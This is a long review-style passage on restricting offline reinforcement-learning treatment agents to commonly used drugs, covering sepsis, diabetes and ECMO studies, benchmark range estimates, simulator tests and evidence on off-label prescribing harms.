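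A policy can be hard to evaluate even when the agent chooses from a short list of drugs. Choosing whichever of the two most common arthritis treatments looked better cut the effective sample size from 406 to 19. In the largest group of arthritis patients, fewer than 7% switched drugs at any visit. The second most common treatment can therefore be rare, and if an agent often chooses it, soon few patients in the data match the agent's choices.

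Softer restrictions helped even less. Effective sample sizes were still between 6 and 19 for conservative Q-learning and for batch-constrained Q-learning, which confines an agent to choices like those in its data.

### The AI Clinician and rare doses in sepsis

The best-known clinical agent is the AI Clinician, a 2018 sepsis agent by Komorowski and colleagues. Many later studies copy its 25 dose combinations. According to Satija and colleagues, its developers removed treatments from the data where doctors had rarely used them in a given state, so it was already a crude form of restricted agent. In 2020, Ji and colleagues examined the model and still found clinically implausible recommendations for unexpectedly aggressive treatment.

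The AI Clinician's policy also scored poorly in a later comparison in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026). The comparison used fitted Q-evaluation with a reward of 1 for survival and −1 for death. The policy scored 0.487, compared with 0.528 for the clinicians, and it also scored lower than the clinicians in two other intensive-care databases.

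Satija and colleagues studied the problem using data from 20,954 patients and the AI Clinician's design. They kept the rare treatments in the data and applied the 10-point penalty described earlier. Survival earned 100 points and death −100. They trained an ordinary agent and a constrained one, which had to stay close to the clinicians' choices and, by its own estimates, match them on both the survival and penalty scores. The reported scores are doubly robust estimates, averaged over ten splits of the data.

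| Policy | Goal | Survival score | Rarity charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary agent | Survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Constrained agent | Survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Ordinary agent | Survival and rarity equally | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Constrained agent | Survival and rarity equally | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary agent | Rarity only | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| Constrained agent | Rarity only | 76.1 | 0.07 |

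If each rare treatment counts for 10 points and later rewards are not discounted, clinicians gave about 1.4 rare treatments per patient. The ordinary agent gave twice as many when it pursued survival alone, but only about one for every four patients when it gave rarity and survival equal weight.

With a simple penalty for rare treatments, the ordinary and constrained agents scored almost the same, so the formal constraint added little. The constraint mattered when the goal was badly chosen. When the only goal was to avoid rare treatments, nothing in it distinguished one common treatment from another, and the ordinary agent's survival score fell below the clinicians', while the constrained agent's was above it.

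Oddly, the constrained agent that optimized only for survival scored 66.1 on survival in the table, 20 points less than the one that also took rarity into account. If both had worked under the same limits, the first could have matched that score by adopting the second's policy. The researchers tuned the agents' settings on separate validation patients, which probably allowed one agent to depart much further from the clinicians' decisions than the other.

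In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors most often gave no vasopressor. The ordinary survival-only agent recommended one in 562 of these states (78%), including a large dose in 295. The constrained agent that also weighed rarity recommended one in 93, including a large dose in 47. These are counts of states, which can hold very different numbers of patients. Even so, the ordinary agent's advice differed greatly from doctors' usual practice, and the restriction removed most of that difference.

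It is much less clear that the restriction made the agent worse by the full 11 points of survival score in the table. Ignoring the discount, the clinicians' 64.8 corresponds to a mortality of about 18%, the unrestricted agent's 97.7 to about 1%, and the restricted agent's 86.8 to about 7%. The unrestricted agent's score implausibly requires better-timed fluids and vasopressors to save nearly everyone who now dies of sepsis in intensive care. The restricted agent's score would still require them to prevent more than 60% of those deaths. Both agents' scores are probably inflated, the unrestricted agent's more so. Some of the 11 points may be a real loss, but the study can't separate that from inflation that the restriction removed.

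Satija and colleagues also trained an ordinary agent with no goal. It scored −89.4, which would mean that about 95% of patients die. In the other sepsis study, random treatment scored 97.9, or 99% survival. The two policies differ slightly, because an agent without a goal may break every tie in favour of the same treatment. But neither takes survival into account, and their estimated scores are almost as far apart as the scale allows.

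Deleting rare treatments from the data harmed performance far more than penalizing them did. After all state-treatment combinations with fewer than 100 uses were removed, the ordinary agent scored 11.3 on survival, against 66.0 for the clinicians on the same test. The approach with a separate rarity penalty still scored 86.8. The threshold was severe for this dataset. Using each of the 18,750 combinations of 750 states and 25 treatments 100 times would take nearly 1.9 million decisions, or about 90 per patient, which is 15 days of care in four-hour steps. Most combinations must therefore have been removed.

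### Adding guideline rules

Available estimates suggest that imposing guideline rules can reduce an agent's performance only slightly. Liang and colleagues trained sepsis agents on 15,415 intensive-care stays, with nine possible treatments. They used the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines to define violations, such as giving high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids or continuing aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised. The restricted agents had to keep the average violation rate below 10%.

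| Policy | Guideline violations | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Agent using measurements only, unrestricted | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Agent using measurements only, restricted | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Agent also using notes, unrestricted | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Agent also using notes, restricted | 5.3% | 0.662 |

For the agent that used only measurements, the restriction reduced violations to the clinicians' level. The loss of 0.009 in value corresponds to about half a percentage point of survival. The second agent, which could use clinical notes and the timing of notes and measurements, broke fewer rules even without a restriction. Some violations may therefore come from the agent misjudging how ill the patient is.

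Other attempts to build guidelines into training have worked less well, including Zhang and Mi's use of penalties in sepsis treatment and den Hengst and colleagues' use of an extra reward in ventilation.

Half a percentage point is also far too small for the method to measure reliably. In Liang and colleagues' data, 13.2% of patients died, so the average reward under the doctors' actual care was about 0.74 before discounting. Discounting over 18 decisions could lower this only to about 0.6, yet the method's estimate for clinicians is 0.528. The test patients may have been unusually ill, or the model used to represent the clinicians may have imitated them poorly. Otherwise, the method underestimated the value of the doctors' actual care by several times the apparent loss in performance from the restriction. The agents' estimates may share this error, in which case the comparison between them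 is more reliable than the individual figures.

The published confidence intervals don't capture error from the model extrapolating wrongly for treatments that doctors seldom gave. They come from resampling patients, so they show how much the estimate varies with the sample. If the model extrapolates wrongly, it will do so in nearly every resample. The interval for the unrestricted agent with notes is narrow, from 0.673 to 0.686, even though the agent's effective sample size under importance weighting was 5.8.

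Nambiar and colleagues tested a guideline filter on a choice between drug classes, which makes their study more relevant to restricted drug lists than most of the sepsis work. They used 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit the agent could keep, raise or lower the current doses, or start one of ten kinds of drug. Four rules limited it:

- no new metformin-type drug if kidney function is very low
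- no new SGLT2 inhibitor if kidney function is moderately low
- no new GLP-1 drug for a patient who has had pancreatitis
- no new sulphonylurea for a patient over 70

The rules block a drug only for patients it might harm, so even drugs that doctors rarely use remain available to everyone else. The researchers trained the agents without the rules, then used the rules to filter the trained policies.

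The filter hardly affected the standard conservative Q-learning agent, which already followed each rule at least 98.7% of the time. Its score, a weighted importance sampling estimate, rose from 3.65 to 3.70. The score of a version trained on rebalanced data, in which rare treatments appear more often, fell from 5.7 to 4.7, while that of an ordinary deep Q-learning agent rose from −3.1 to −0.2. With only three runs per agent and standard deviations of up to 3.2 points, these results do not show that the filter helped or harmed patients.

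The deep Q-learning agent also shows that a few rules may do little to make an agent's behaviour normal. With the filter, all its prescriptions were permitted, but they matched the doctors' at only 1.6% of visits, compared with 1.5% without the filter. When blood sugar was above target, doctors added or increased a drug at 40% of visits. The agent did so at 97.5% of visits without the filter and 97.1% with it. The restricted ovarian cancer agent similarly combined common drugs in ways that few oncologists would.

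Every agent in the study outscored the doctors, who scored −6.7, but this comparison is weak. Patients averaged 18 visits each, and the standard conservative agent agreed with doctors at 62.5% of visits. If agreement at each visit were independent, about one patient in 4,700 would have received treatment that matched the agent's choices at every visit, or about three of the roughly 14,000 patients in the test data. Agreement is surely not independent, since many patients stay on the same drugs, but the score must still depend heavily on a small share of patients.

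The doctors' score is also suspect. Its standard deviation across the three runs was 3.5, far more than expected for the average outcome of 14,000 people. The researchers seem to have weighted the doctors' patients too, dividing a fixed probability by the predicted probability of each recorded treatment, which gives the most weight to patients whose treatment was hardest to predict. If so, −6.7 is not the average result of ordinary care, and averaging the recorded outcomes would have given a fairer baseline.

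### Keeping the agent inside its data

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues varied the count threshold. They used about 6,000 hours of records from 78 children on ECMO support, and the agent decided each hour whether to raise, lower or keep four settings, such as blood flow and oxygen. The study concerns machine settings rather than drugs, but few others report the same agent at several thresholds. The reward combines physiological stability with neurological injury, and a child's first abnormal neurological assessment subtracts 5 points from it.

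| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |
| Restricted, at least 15 uses | −3.56 | 9% |
| Restricted, at least 10 uses | −3.56 | 11% |
| Restricted, at least 5 uses | −3.04 | 20% |
| Unrestricted | −0.18 | 68% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 recorded uses nearly halved the disagreement with clinicians and lowered the estimated value by half a point. Raising it again to 15 made little difference. At 15, the agent has almost no choice of adjustments left. With 100 clusters of similar states and two thirds of the children used for training, each cluster contains only about 40 hours of data. To reach the threshold, an adjustment must have occurred in more than a third of the hours in a typical cluster, but clinicians usually leave the settings alone.

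The researchers prefer the threshold of 5 because it does best on a score that weights estimated value and agreement equally. Someone could reasonably weight them differently for children on life support.

The unrestricted agent's lead of nearly three points is hard to interpret because the evaluation will tend to share the agent's chance errors. For fitted Q-evaluation, the researchers used the same model type, settings and training children as for the agents. Only the starting states came from children the agent had not seen. A stricter test would fit the evaluation model to other patients, although with 78 children, few are available for this.

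Yan and colleagues used 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis to test restricting agents to familiar patient states and treatments. The restriction had its largest effect on agents that learned inside a model of how patients respond. One of these already had limits on low oxygen and low urine output, but they were not enough to keep its treatment sensible. Without the restriction, it matched the doctors in 0.004% of decisions, and its fluid doses varied about 76 times as much as theirs on the study's measure of dose changes. With the restriction, it matched them in 55% of decisions, and its doses were as steady as theirs.

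The same restriction slightly raised estimated mortality under agents that were already cautious. For one conservative Q-learning agent, estimated mortality rose from 4.9% to 5.5% as its agreement with doctors rose from 79% to 91%. For a variant, it rose from 4.8% to 5.2% with no change in agreement. All four mortality estimates are below the 6.3% estimated for the doctors.

### Agents look better the further they stray from doctors

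Across these studies, estimated results tend to improve as agreement with doctors falls. In the ECMO study, each step away from the clinicians' decisions gave an equal or higher estimated value. In Yan and colleagues' study, agents that agreed with doctors in 79% to 91% of decisions had an estimated mortality of 4.8% to 5.5%, compared with 1.4% and 2.3% for two agents that agreed in 55% to 57%. The sepsis scores in Matsson and colleagues' comparison follow a similar pattern, with conservative Q-learning the main exception.

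Policies further from doctors' usual practice may score higher because doctors are missing large benefits, so that each departure from their habits helps. Or the estimates may become less accurate with distance, with errors that mostly make the agents look better because researchers train them to seek high estimates. Both explanations could be partly true. The random sepsis policy is good evidence for the second, because it was as far from doctors' practice as any policy and used no medical knowledge, yet it scored highest. It was not trained to seek high estimates either, so having too few matching patients can be enough to produce an extreme score.

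Subtracting the restricted agent's score from the unrestricted agent's, as one might with Satija's 97.7 and 86.8, will tend to overstate how much performance the restriction sacrifices, because the unrestricted score is less reliable and probably more inflated. The result could suggest a large loss where the restriction actually saved lives.

A higher score after loosening a restriction is weak evidence that the restriction was too tight, because a looser agent would probably score higher even if the doctors' decisions left no room for improvement. When Nambiar and colleagues cut the weight that keeps conservative Q-learning close to the doctors' choices from 1.0 to 0.1, its diabetes score rose from 3.7 to 5.5 and its sepsis score from 0.175 to 0.203. There may well be room for improvement in the diabetes clinics, where doctors made no change at about half of the visits at which blood sugar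 was above target.

Deferral doesn't avoid the problem, because the diuretic agent described earlier keeps the decisions where it estimates the largest difference in survival, and large estimated differences are partly due to chance errors.

### Confounding can flatter common treatments

Scores are also inaccurate when doctors act on information missing from the records. Neither more patients nor a higher effective sample size will fix this. The error can make a policy of giving only common treatments look better than it is.

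Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state. Doctors give no vasopressor to 900 of them, and 10% die. They give one to the other 100, who look worse at the bedside in ways nobody records, and 30% die. Overall mortality is 12%. A policy that always follows the most common choice would withhold the drug from everyone. Importance weighting drops the 100 treated patients and estimates a mortality of 10%, with an effective sample size of 900. Fitted Q-evaluation gives the same answer, because its only data on untreated patients also come from the healthier 900.

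If half of the 100 sicker patients would have died without the drug, the policy's true mortality is 14%. It causes two extra deaths per hundred patients, although it appears to prevent two. Matsson and colleagues estimated a sepsis gain from 71.6 to 74.1 for the most common treatment, which is a little over one percentage point of survival. Much milder confounding than in this example could produce that gain. They acknowledge that unrecorded influences may remain, and warn that these may inflate the scores of policies that pick the best-looking treatment.

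Confounding and small samples can bias a sepsis agent in opposite directions. Doctors give vasopressors to sicker patients, so confounding should make the drugs look harmful and lead an agent to use them less. Matsson and colleagues mention a 2017 agent by Raghu and colleagues that gave severely ill patients lower vasopressor doses than clinicians did. The aggressive agents that Ji and colleagues described made the opposite error, which Satija and colleagues attributed to small samples. Restricting rare treatments can correct this overtreatment but would not correct undertreatment, since giving too little of a drug is often the most common choice in the records.

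Fuller records can reduce confounding. Liang and colleagues added notes containing some of what nurses and doctors noticed, but point out that conversations and bedside impressions often go unrecorded. They suggest running an agent silently alongside clinicians and logging its advice next to the treatment each patient receives. This would show how often the agent and clinicians disagree and let doctors judge whether the advice looks dangerous. But doctors would still choose the treatments, for reasons that may be missing from the records. Researchers would have to randomize which patients' doctors receive the agent's advice to learn whether following it improves survival.

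## Tests in simulators whose true dynamics are known

A restriction reduces an agent's best possible performance by the difference between the best result it could achieve with every treatment and the best it could achieve with only the allowed ones. Both results depend on the true effect of each treatment in each patient state, which hospital records don't contain. A simulator's rules specify these effects, so researchers can compute both results exactly. They can also generate artificial records with the simulator, train an agent on those records alone, and then score its policy under the simulator's rules.

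A test result from a simulator with known dynamics applies to that simulator, and a real disease may follow different rules. A simulator fitted to patient data offers less certainty, because its builders had to guess what the rarely used treatments do.

### A benchmark with mostly invented outcomes

The ICU-Sepsis simulator has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations. Doctors used the treatment more than 20 times in only 2,238 of these. Choudhary and colleagues had to invent the outcomes for the other 15,587, about seven eighths of the total. They assumed that a rare treatment acts like the average of the common treatments in the same state.

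With averaging, when an agent picks a rare treatment, the patient in effect receives a common one at random. Choudhary and colleagues regard rare treatments as off limits, and averaging keeps the benchmark compatible with software that cannot use a different list of allowed treatments in each state. They did not mean it as a claim about medicine. The benchmark's software also offers a harsher rule, under which the patient dies at once if the agent picks a rare treatment. They advise against this rule because an agent's score could then mostly reflect how quickly it learned to avoid forbidden treatments.

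Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, scored the same policies under both rules. A random policy keeps 78.0% of patients alive if rare treatments act like the average, but only 0.8% if rare treatments are fatal. Survival under the clinicians' policy falls from 78.2% to 41.6%. Only 12% of the clinicians' decisions involve a rare treatment, but nearly half of their patients receive at least one during their stay.

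The harsher rule is plainly wrong for the clinicians, because about 77% of the real patients survived, which would be impossible if every rare treatment had been fatal. But the clinicians chose which patients got those treatments, so their patients' survival is weak evidence about a policy that would give the same treatments to other people.

### A range instead of a score

Alif and colleagues calculate the range of survival rates consistent with the data on common treatments. They get the lower end by assuming that every patient given a rare treatment dies, which is the worst possible outcome.

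The upper end depends on an assumption called *no hidden benefit*. It holds if giving a rare treatment once, and then continuing with the policy, is no better on average than giving one of the state's common treatments at random. Survival under the averaging rule is then the upper end. Without the assumption, a rare treatment might save everyone who receives it, and the upper end becomes

highest possible survival = survival if rare treatments kill + share of patients who receive one

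For the clinicians, this is 41.6% + 47.6% = 89.2%.

| Policy | Patients given a rare treatment | Survival if rare treatments kill | Survival if they act like the average | Survival if they always save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 0% | 87.51% | 87.51% | 87.51% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, restricted | 0% | 80.34% | 80.34% | 80.34% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, unrestricted | 13.3% | 70.50% | 80.15% | 83.82% |
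| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.58% | 78.18% | 89.20% |
| Random treatment | 98.9% | 0.84% | 78.01% | 99.73% |

Nobody can check the assumption from the benchmark's data. It also comes close to implying that restrictions don't reduce performance. If a rare treatment is never better than a common one chosen at random, it is never better than the best common one either, so an ideal agent would perform just as well without it.

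### Why the restriction looks free

Under both of the benchmark's rules, the best policy never needs a rare treatment, so it achieves 87.5% survival with or without the restriction. Under the averaging rule, an agent can match a rare treatment's result by picking a common treatment at random, and can usually do better by picking the best one. Under the harsher rule, rare treatments kill the patient, so no agent gains by using them. In the earlier trade-off, the benefit of the best excluded drug is therefore zero, whatever that drug would do for real patients.

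The benchmark cannot establish whether masking rare treatments improves survival under batch-constrained Q-learning. Without the mask, the agent picks a rare treatment in 3.4% of decisions. Survival is 80.34% with the mask under any assumption, but could be anywhere from 70.50% to 83.82% without it, depending on the assumption. The mask could therefore prevent almost ten deaths per hundred patients or cause three or four.

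If the rare treatments have no hidden benefit, the mask helps by at least 0.2 percentage points. That conclusion would fail if they had just 5% of the largest hidden benefit they could have.

Most comparisons on the benchmark are this uncertain. Alif and colleagues ran 20 learning methods on each of 50 artificial datasets and compared the resulting policies in pairs. When at least one policy in a pair used rare treatments, the data showed which was better in 46.3% of cases with the assumption, but in only 6.6% without it. Half of the conclusions that needed the assumption would fail if rare treatments had about 9% of their largest possible hidden benefit. Without the assumption, none of a smaller set of 19 policies was certain to beat the clinicians, or even random treatment.

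### Checking the ranges against the truth

Alif and colleagues tested the method in a sepsis simulator that Oberst and Sontag published in 2019. It has 606 patient states and eight treatments, one for each combination of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors. Alif and colleagues simulated doctors treating 2,000 or 10,000 patients, built a benchmark from the records the way ICU-Sepsis was built, and compared its conclusions with the simulator's actual rules.

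The researchers began with the true effects of the common treatments, so only the effects of the rare ones were uncertain. The ranges settled 152,237 comparisons, all correctly. Of these, 110,330 did not need the assumption and so could not have been wrong. The other 41,907 relied on it, so the assumption worked well in this simulator. This was partly because most of the simulated doctors usually gave the best treatment, so the rare treatments were mainly inferior ones. In a set of randomly generated decision problems where the researchers made rare treatments beneficial, 2,342 of the 3,459 conclusions that needed the assumption were wrong.

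A real benchmark also has to estimate the effects of the common treatments. When Alif and colleagues estimated them from the artificial records, 10.6% of settled comparisons were wrong in the sepsis simulator and 9.2% in the random problems. In the sepsis simulator, most of the errors came from comparing two policies that used only common treatments.

Restricting the agent to common treatments removes the uncertainty about rare ones, but the estimates for common treatments still contain chance errors. With 2,000 patients and a threshold of 5 uses, five restricted methods scored 0.444 to 0.453 on the benchmark, ahead of a sixth at 0.440. Under the true rules, the five scored only 0.364 to 0.422, behind the sixth at 0.431. One of the five was incorrectly rated the certain winner on the benchmark 89 times and never correctly.

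Missing information did more damage. When the researchers hid which patients had diabetes, 43.7% of the settled comparisons were wrong.

### The exact cost depends on the doctors

Because the simulator's rules are known, Alif and colleagues also calculated how much a frequency restriction would reduce the performance of an agent that knew every treatment's true effect, for several kinds of simulated doctor. The table covers 10,000 patients and a threshold of 20 uses. Scores run from −1 if every patient dies to 1 if every patient goes home, and the best possible policy scores 0.437.

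| Simulated doctors | Doctors' own score | Cost of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Usually give the best treatment | 0.358 | 0.000 |
| Treat diabetic patients as if they had no diabetes | 0.330 | 0.035 |
| Rarely give vasopressors | 0.160 | 0.117 |
| Rarely give antibiotics | −0.235 | 0.499 |

The restriction does not lower the agent's performance when the doctors are good, because the best treatment is then also a common one. In most states, it was the only treatment the restriction allowed. When the doctors neglect vasopressors, the restriction lowers performance by the equivalent of about 6 in every 100 patients dying instead of being discharged. When they neglect antibiotics, the loss is equivalent to 25 in every 100.

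No intensive-care unit neglects antibiotics for sepsis, but an effective new drug is in a similar position until doctors adopt it.

An agent that must learn from records falls short of these ideal results. With the doctors who rarely give antibiotics, the best restricted policy averaged −0.07 over 30 datasets, but a restricted agent trained on the records averaged −0.21, only slightly better than the doctors.

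### When the longer list wins

*Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared longer and shorter lists in a simulation of prostate cancer. In the model, drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells compete for space. Treatment slows only the sensitive cells, so too much of it removes the competition that holds the resistant cells back.

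Ma and colleagues trained agents with four lists of options, using a model fitted to one real patient. Every 30 days, the agent chooses how many of the next 30 days to treat, based on the size of the tumour. The disease counts as having progressed once the tumour is 20% larger than at the start.

The agent that could choose any number of treatment days from 0 to 30 did best, with a median of about 3,150 days to progression. An agent limited to 0 or 19 days reached 2,934 days, and one limited to 0 or 15 days reached about 234 fewer. The agent limited to 0 or 30 days did worst, even though 30 days is the option closest to standard continuous treatment.

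Two options were nearly as good as 31, but only because the researchers had already searched the simulator for this patient's best treatment length. Across seven patients, the best fixed length ranged from 15 to 30 days, so a list that suits one patient may be a poor fit for another. The agent with the full range could also adjust treatment to the tumour, favouring 3 days while the tumour was small and 23 days when it was close to progression.

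The ovarian cancer agent, by contrast, never found the best policy on its longer list. Ma and colleagues' agent had an easier task, because its simulated tumour always responds to treatment in the same way and its options differ only in the number of days on one drug. Its success is evidence that a needlessly short list can make an agent perform much worse, but not that an agent can safely choose among unfamiliar drugs.

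### A short list makes learning easier

In *Where to Intervene*, Zhang and Cai (2025) added useless controls to simulated robots to measure how much a short list of controls helps an agent learn. The useless controls don't change the best possible score, because an agent can learn to ignore them, so any gain from removing them must come from easier learning.

The method gives each control a decoy, a second setting drawn at random from the same policy but never applied. It keeps a control only if the real setting predicts what happens next clearly better than decoys do. With 50 useless controls, a four-legged robot scored 152 when the agent learned with all the controls and 572 when it used only those the method kept. An agent that had only the useful controls from the start scored 568. A larger neural network did not solve the problem.

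Zhang and Cai also tested the method on sepsis, using a simulator fitted to MIMIC-III records. The full list of treatments included vasopressors and fluids, as well as beta-blockers, diuretics and other drugs with little relevance to sepsis. The agent restricted to the selected treatments learned more steadily and earned more reward than the agent with the full list. Because the simulator is itself a fitted model, this result is evidence about how easily the agent learns, not whether real patients would benefit.

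The reward mainly followed the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, so a list built this way can leave out a diuretic that a patient needs for another condition. Zhang and Cai acknowledge that their method may miss important treatments with weak effects. But because it selects treatments by their effect, it could keep a powerful drug that doctors rarely use.

Which options remain matters in simulators too. In a pole-balancing task, *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) compared the full set of actions with short lists chosen to represent it. Agents using the short lists earned almost the same reward, with less training time and steadier results. Lists based on frequency of use aren't chosen to represent the full set, so the five most common regimens for a cancer might all be variations on the same platinum drug.

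### Protection from bad estimates

Longer training can make up for a long list of drugs to choose from, but it can't correct for records in which a rarely used treatment did well by chance. Restricting the agent to standard, well-evidenced drugs can keep it from relying on such records.

Choudhary and colleagues built a version of ICU-Sepsis with a threshold of 5 uses instead of 20. The best policy's survival rose from 88% to 96%, compared with 77% among the real patients. The researchers suspect, probably rightly, that this policy was exploiting rare treatments that had gone well by chance, so the stricter threshold may not really lower survival by eight percentage points. When they removed treatments from the lists at random, the policy's results varied more than those of the best policy under the stricter threshold, as one would expect if it depended on a few lucky outcomes.

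In one set of records from 10,000 patients in the sepsis simulator, whose rules are known, the best policy appeared to score 0.475 with a threshold of 5 and 0.443 with a threshold of 20. The true maximum was 0.437 at both thresholds, so the stricter threshold reduced an overestimate and did not lower the best achievable performance. With only 2,000 patients, the stricter threshold barely reduced the overestimate (an apparent score of 0.474 rather than 0.478), perhaps because even the common treatments then had little data. Some of the overestimate may also come from patient states that the benchmark leaves out.

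Caution also helped when Alif and colleagues chose among finished policies. For each of the two rules for rare treatments, they picked the top-ranked policy and measured how much true performance this choice lost. With 10,000 patients, a threshold of 20 and doctors who usually gave the best treatment, the loss under the averaging rule was 28% of the gap between the doctors and the best possible policy. Under the rule that assumes rare treatments kill, the loss was only 7%.

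The cautious rule did better even with the doctors who rarely gave vasopressors, losing 3% of the gap compared with 13%. Restricting the agent reduces performance in that setting, but distrusting policies that relied on little data was still safer. However, the averaging rule ranked policies more accurately in the random problems where rare treatments were beneficial.

Whether an agent has to learn with the restriction in place is less clear. Across the sepsis settings, none of 12 methods designed to respect the restriction beat the simpler approach of training an agent without it and then replacing the agent's rare choices with random common ones. That agent used implicit Q-learning, which already avoids relying on unrecorded treatments, so the replacement had little to correct. In the random problems, several of the 12 methods did clearly better than the simpler approach.

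In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested protection from bad estimates but did not compare lists of different lengths. They fitted simulators to individual sepsis patients and used a well-trained agent to generate treatment records in each. Other agents learned from those records alone and then treated the same simulated patient. The simulators are only models of the real patients, but they serve as the truth for this test because they also produced the records.

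An ordinary deep Q-network kept blood lactate, a warning sign in sepsis, below the danger level 83.7% of the time. A cautious form of conservative Q-learning, which penalises states and treatments with little data, did so 99.9% of the time. Patients treated by the cautious method also had less organ failure after 96 hours, averaging a SOFA score of 5.8 compared with 7.8. The test covered only ten patients, and their results with the ordinary agent varied widely. When the agents learned from the pooled records of similar patients instead, the two methods had similar lactate results, at 89.1% and 89.7%.

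The agent that generated the records outperformed both, with lactate at a safe level throughout and a SOFA score of 5.2, so an agent that stayed close to those records was likely to perform well.

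## Evidence from prescribing: are standard drugs safer for patients?

The safety case for standard drugs does not depend on survival estimates, which mostly leave out side effects. It rests on three premises:

- Doctors know the harms and proper doses of standard drugs.
- Clinicians can check a familiar choice and monitor the patient who receives it.
- An agent repeats its errors in every similar patient.

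No trial seems to have compared patients of a restricted AI prescriber with patients of an unrestricted one. The nearest evidence comes from studies of off-label prescribing, in which doctors use a drug for a purpose or in a way that the regulator has not approved. Some off-label treatments are routine, so these studies are more relevant to limiting an agent to approved treatments than to limiting it to frequently used ones.

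### Off-label prescriptions in Quebec

A few patients are not enough to reveal a drug's harms. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in ten, and the records contain four patients who took it, there is a 66% chance that none of them had the reaction. For a reaction that affects one patient in a hundred, about 300 patients must take the drug to give a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and most standard drugs have long since been used in more patients than that.

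*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) examined whether patients on less established treatments suffer more harm. It followed 46,021 primary-care patients in Quebec who started 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The clinics' electronic record included the reason for each prescription and its outcome, so the researchers could tell which uses were off-label. Healio's *Off-label drug use linked to adverse drug events* (2015) reports that 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and about four fifths of those lacked strong scientific evidence. The study counted 3,484 adverse events, each of which led the patient to stop the drug, according to MDedge.

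| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 (comparison group) |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label, without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
| Off-label, with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

At these rates, about 1.5% of approved prescriptions and 2.6% of poorly supported off-label ones would lead to an adverse event within a year. Off-label uses with strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two off-label groups about one time in a hundred. On these figures, a list that includes well-supported off-label uses, as guidelines do, would be about as safe as one limited to approved uses.

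Differences between patients may explain some of the higher rate of adverse events with off-label drugs. *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, quotes Dreischulte, who was not surprised by the results because patients who receive off-label drugs are likely to be more vulnerable already. Eguale and colleagues adjusted for several differences between patients, but the 54% increase for off-label use is small next to some of the other effects they measured. Patients taking five to seven drugs had more than three times the hazard of the comparison group, and anti-infective drugs had over six times the hazard of theirs. A modest unrecorded difference in how ill the patients were could therefore account for much of the off-label result.

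Patients who saw the same doctor more consistently had more recorded events, perhaps because a regular doctor notices more of them. The count also leaves out harm from a drug that the patient keeps taking.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Quebec study's design in adults. At an Italian children's hospital, *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* found adverse reactions with 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of approved ones. The odds of a reaction were much higher in children taking two or three off-label drugs, but these children may also have been the sickest. With 230 patients, the Italian study was too small to detect a difference as large as the one in Quebec.

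Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, linked off-label use to worse health among 46,770 Americans. They measured prescriptions and health over the same period, so poor health may have led to the off-label prescriptions. They also found that off-label prescriptions were less likely to be contraindicated than approved ones (48.8% against 56.2%), which is more useful to anyone designing a list. A drug is contraindicated when another of the patient's conditions makes its risks outweigh its benefits. The measure is broad because it flags any recorded condition that a drug database lists against the drug, and doctors must have accepted many of these risks knowingly. Still, a list that only matches drugs to diseases will miss such conflicts. An agent also needs rules about the individual patient, like the kidney and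 pancreatitis rules that Nambiar and colleagues used in diabetes.

### The clinical record of aldesleukin

Aldesleukin, the drug that Murphy and colleagues' unrestricted agent came to favour, is rarely used for ovarian cancer, but doctors know its harms well. *The Use of Registries to Improve Cancer Treatment* (Kaufman, Wong and colleagues, 2014) reviews its history. The FDA approved it in 1992 for kidney cancer that has spread, after trials in which tumours shrank in 15% of 255 patients and disappeared in 7%. It approved the drug for advanced melanoma in 1998, after similar results in 270 patients. Among those whose tumours disappeared, the median time without disease was more than 12 years.

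The approved dose is 600,000 units per kilogram, infused every eight hours for up to 14 doses. After nine days of rest, the patient may receive up to 14 more. At this dose the drug makes small blood vessels leak, which causes low blood pressure, a racing heart and swelling. It can also impair the kidneys, inflame the heart muscle, disturb the heart's rhythm and cause hallucinations. Patients therefore receive it in hospital from specially trained staff. Most of the effects go away when treatment stops.

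Kaufman and colleagues cite evidence that these harms became less frequent and less severe as staff learned to recognise them and to delay or stop doses in time. Two of the paper's authors worked for the company that sponsored the registry it describes, so this evidence calls for some caution. If the improvement is real, it supports the premise that staff familiarity with a drug protects patients. But the staff who gained this familiarity worked at about 60 American centres, and staff elsewhere would not gain it just because aldesleukin was on an approved list.

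Murphy and colleagues' agent could not benefit from a known dose either, because it chose a drug for the month but not a dose or route. Each approved round of treatment lasts less than five days, and the approved schedule includes nothing like giving the drug almost continuously for years.

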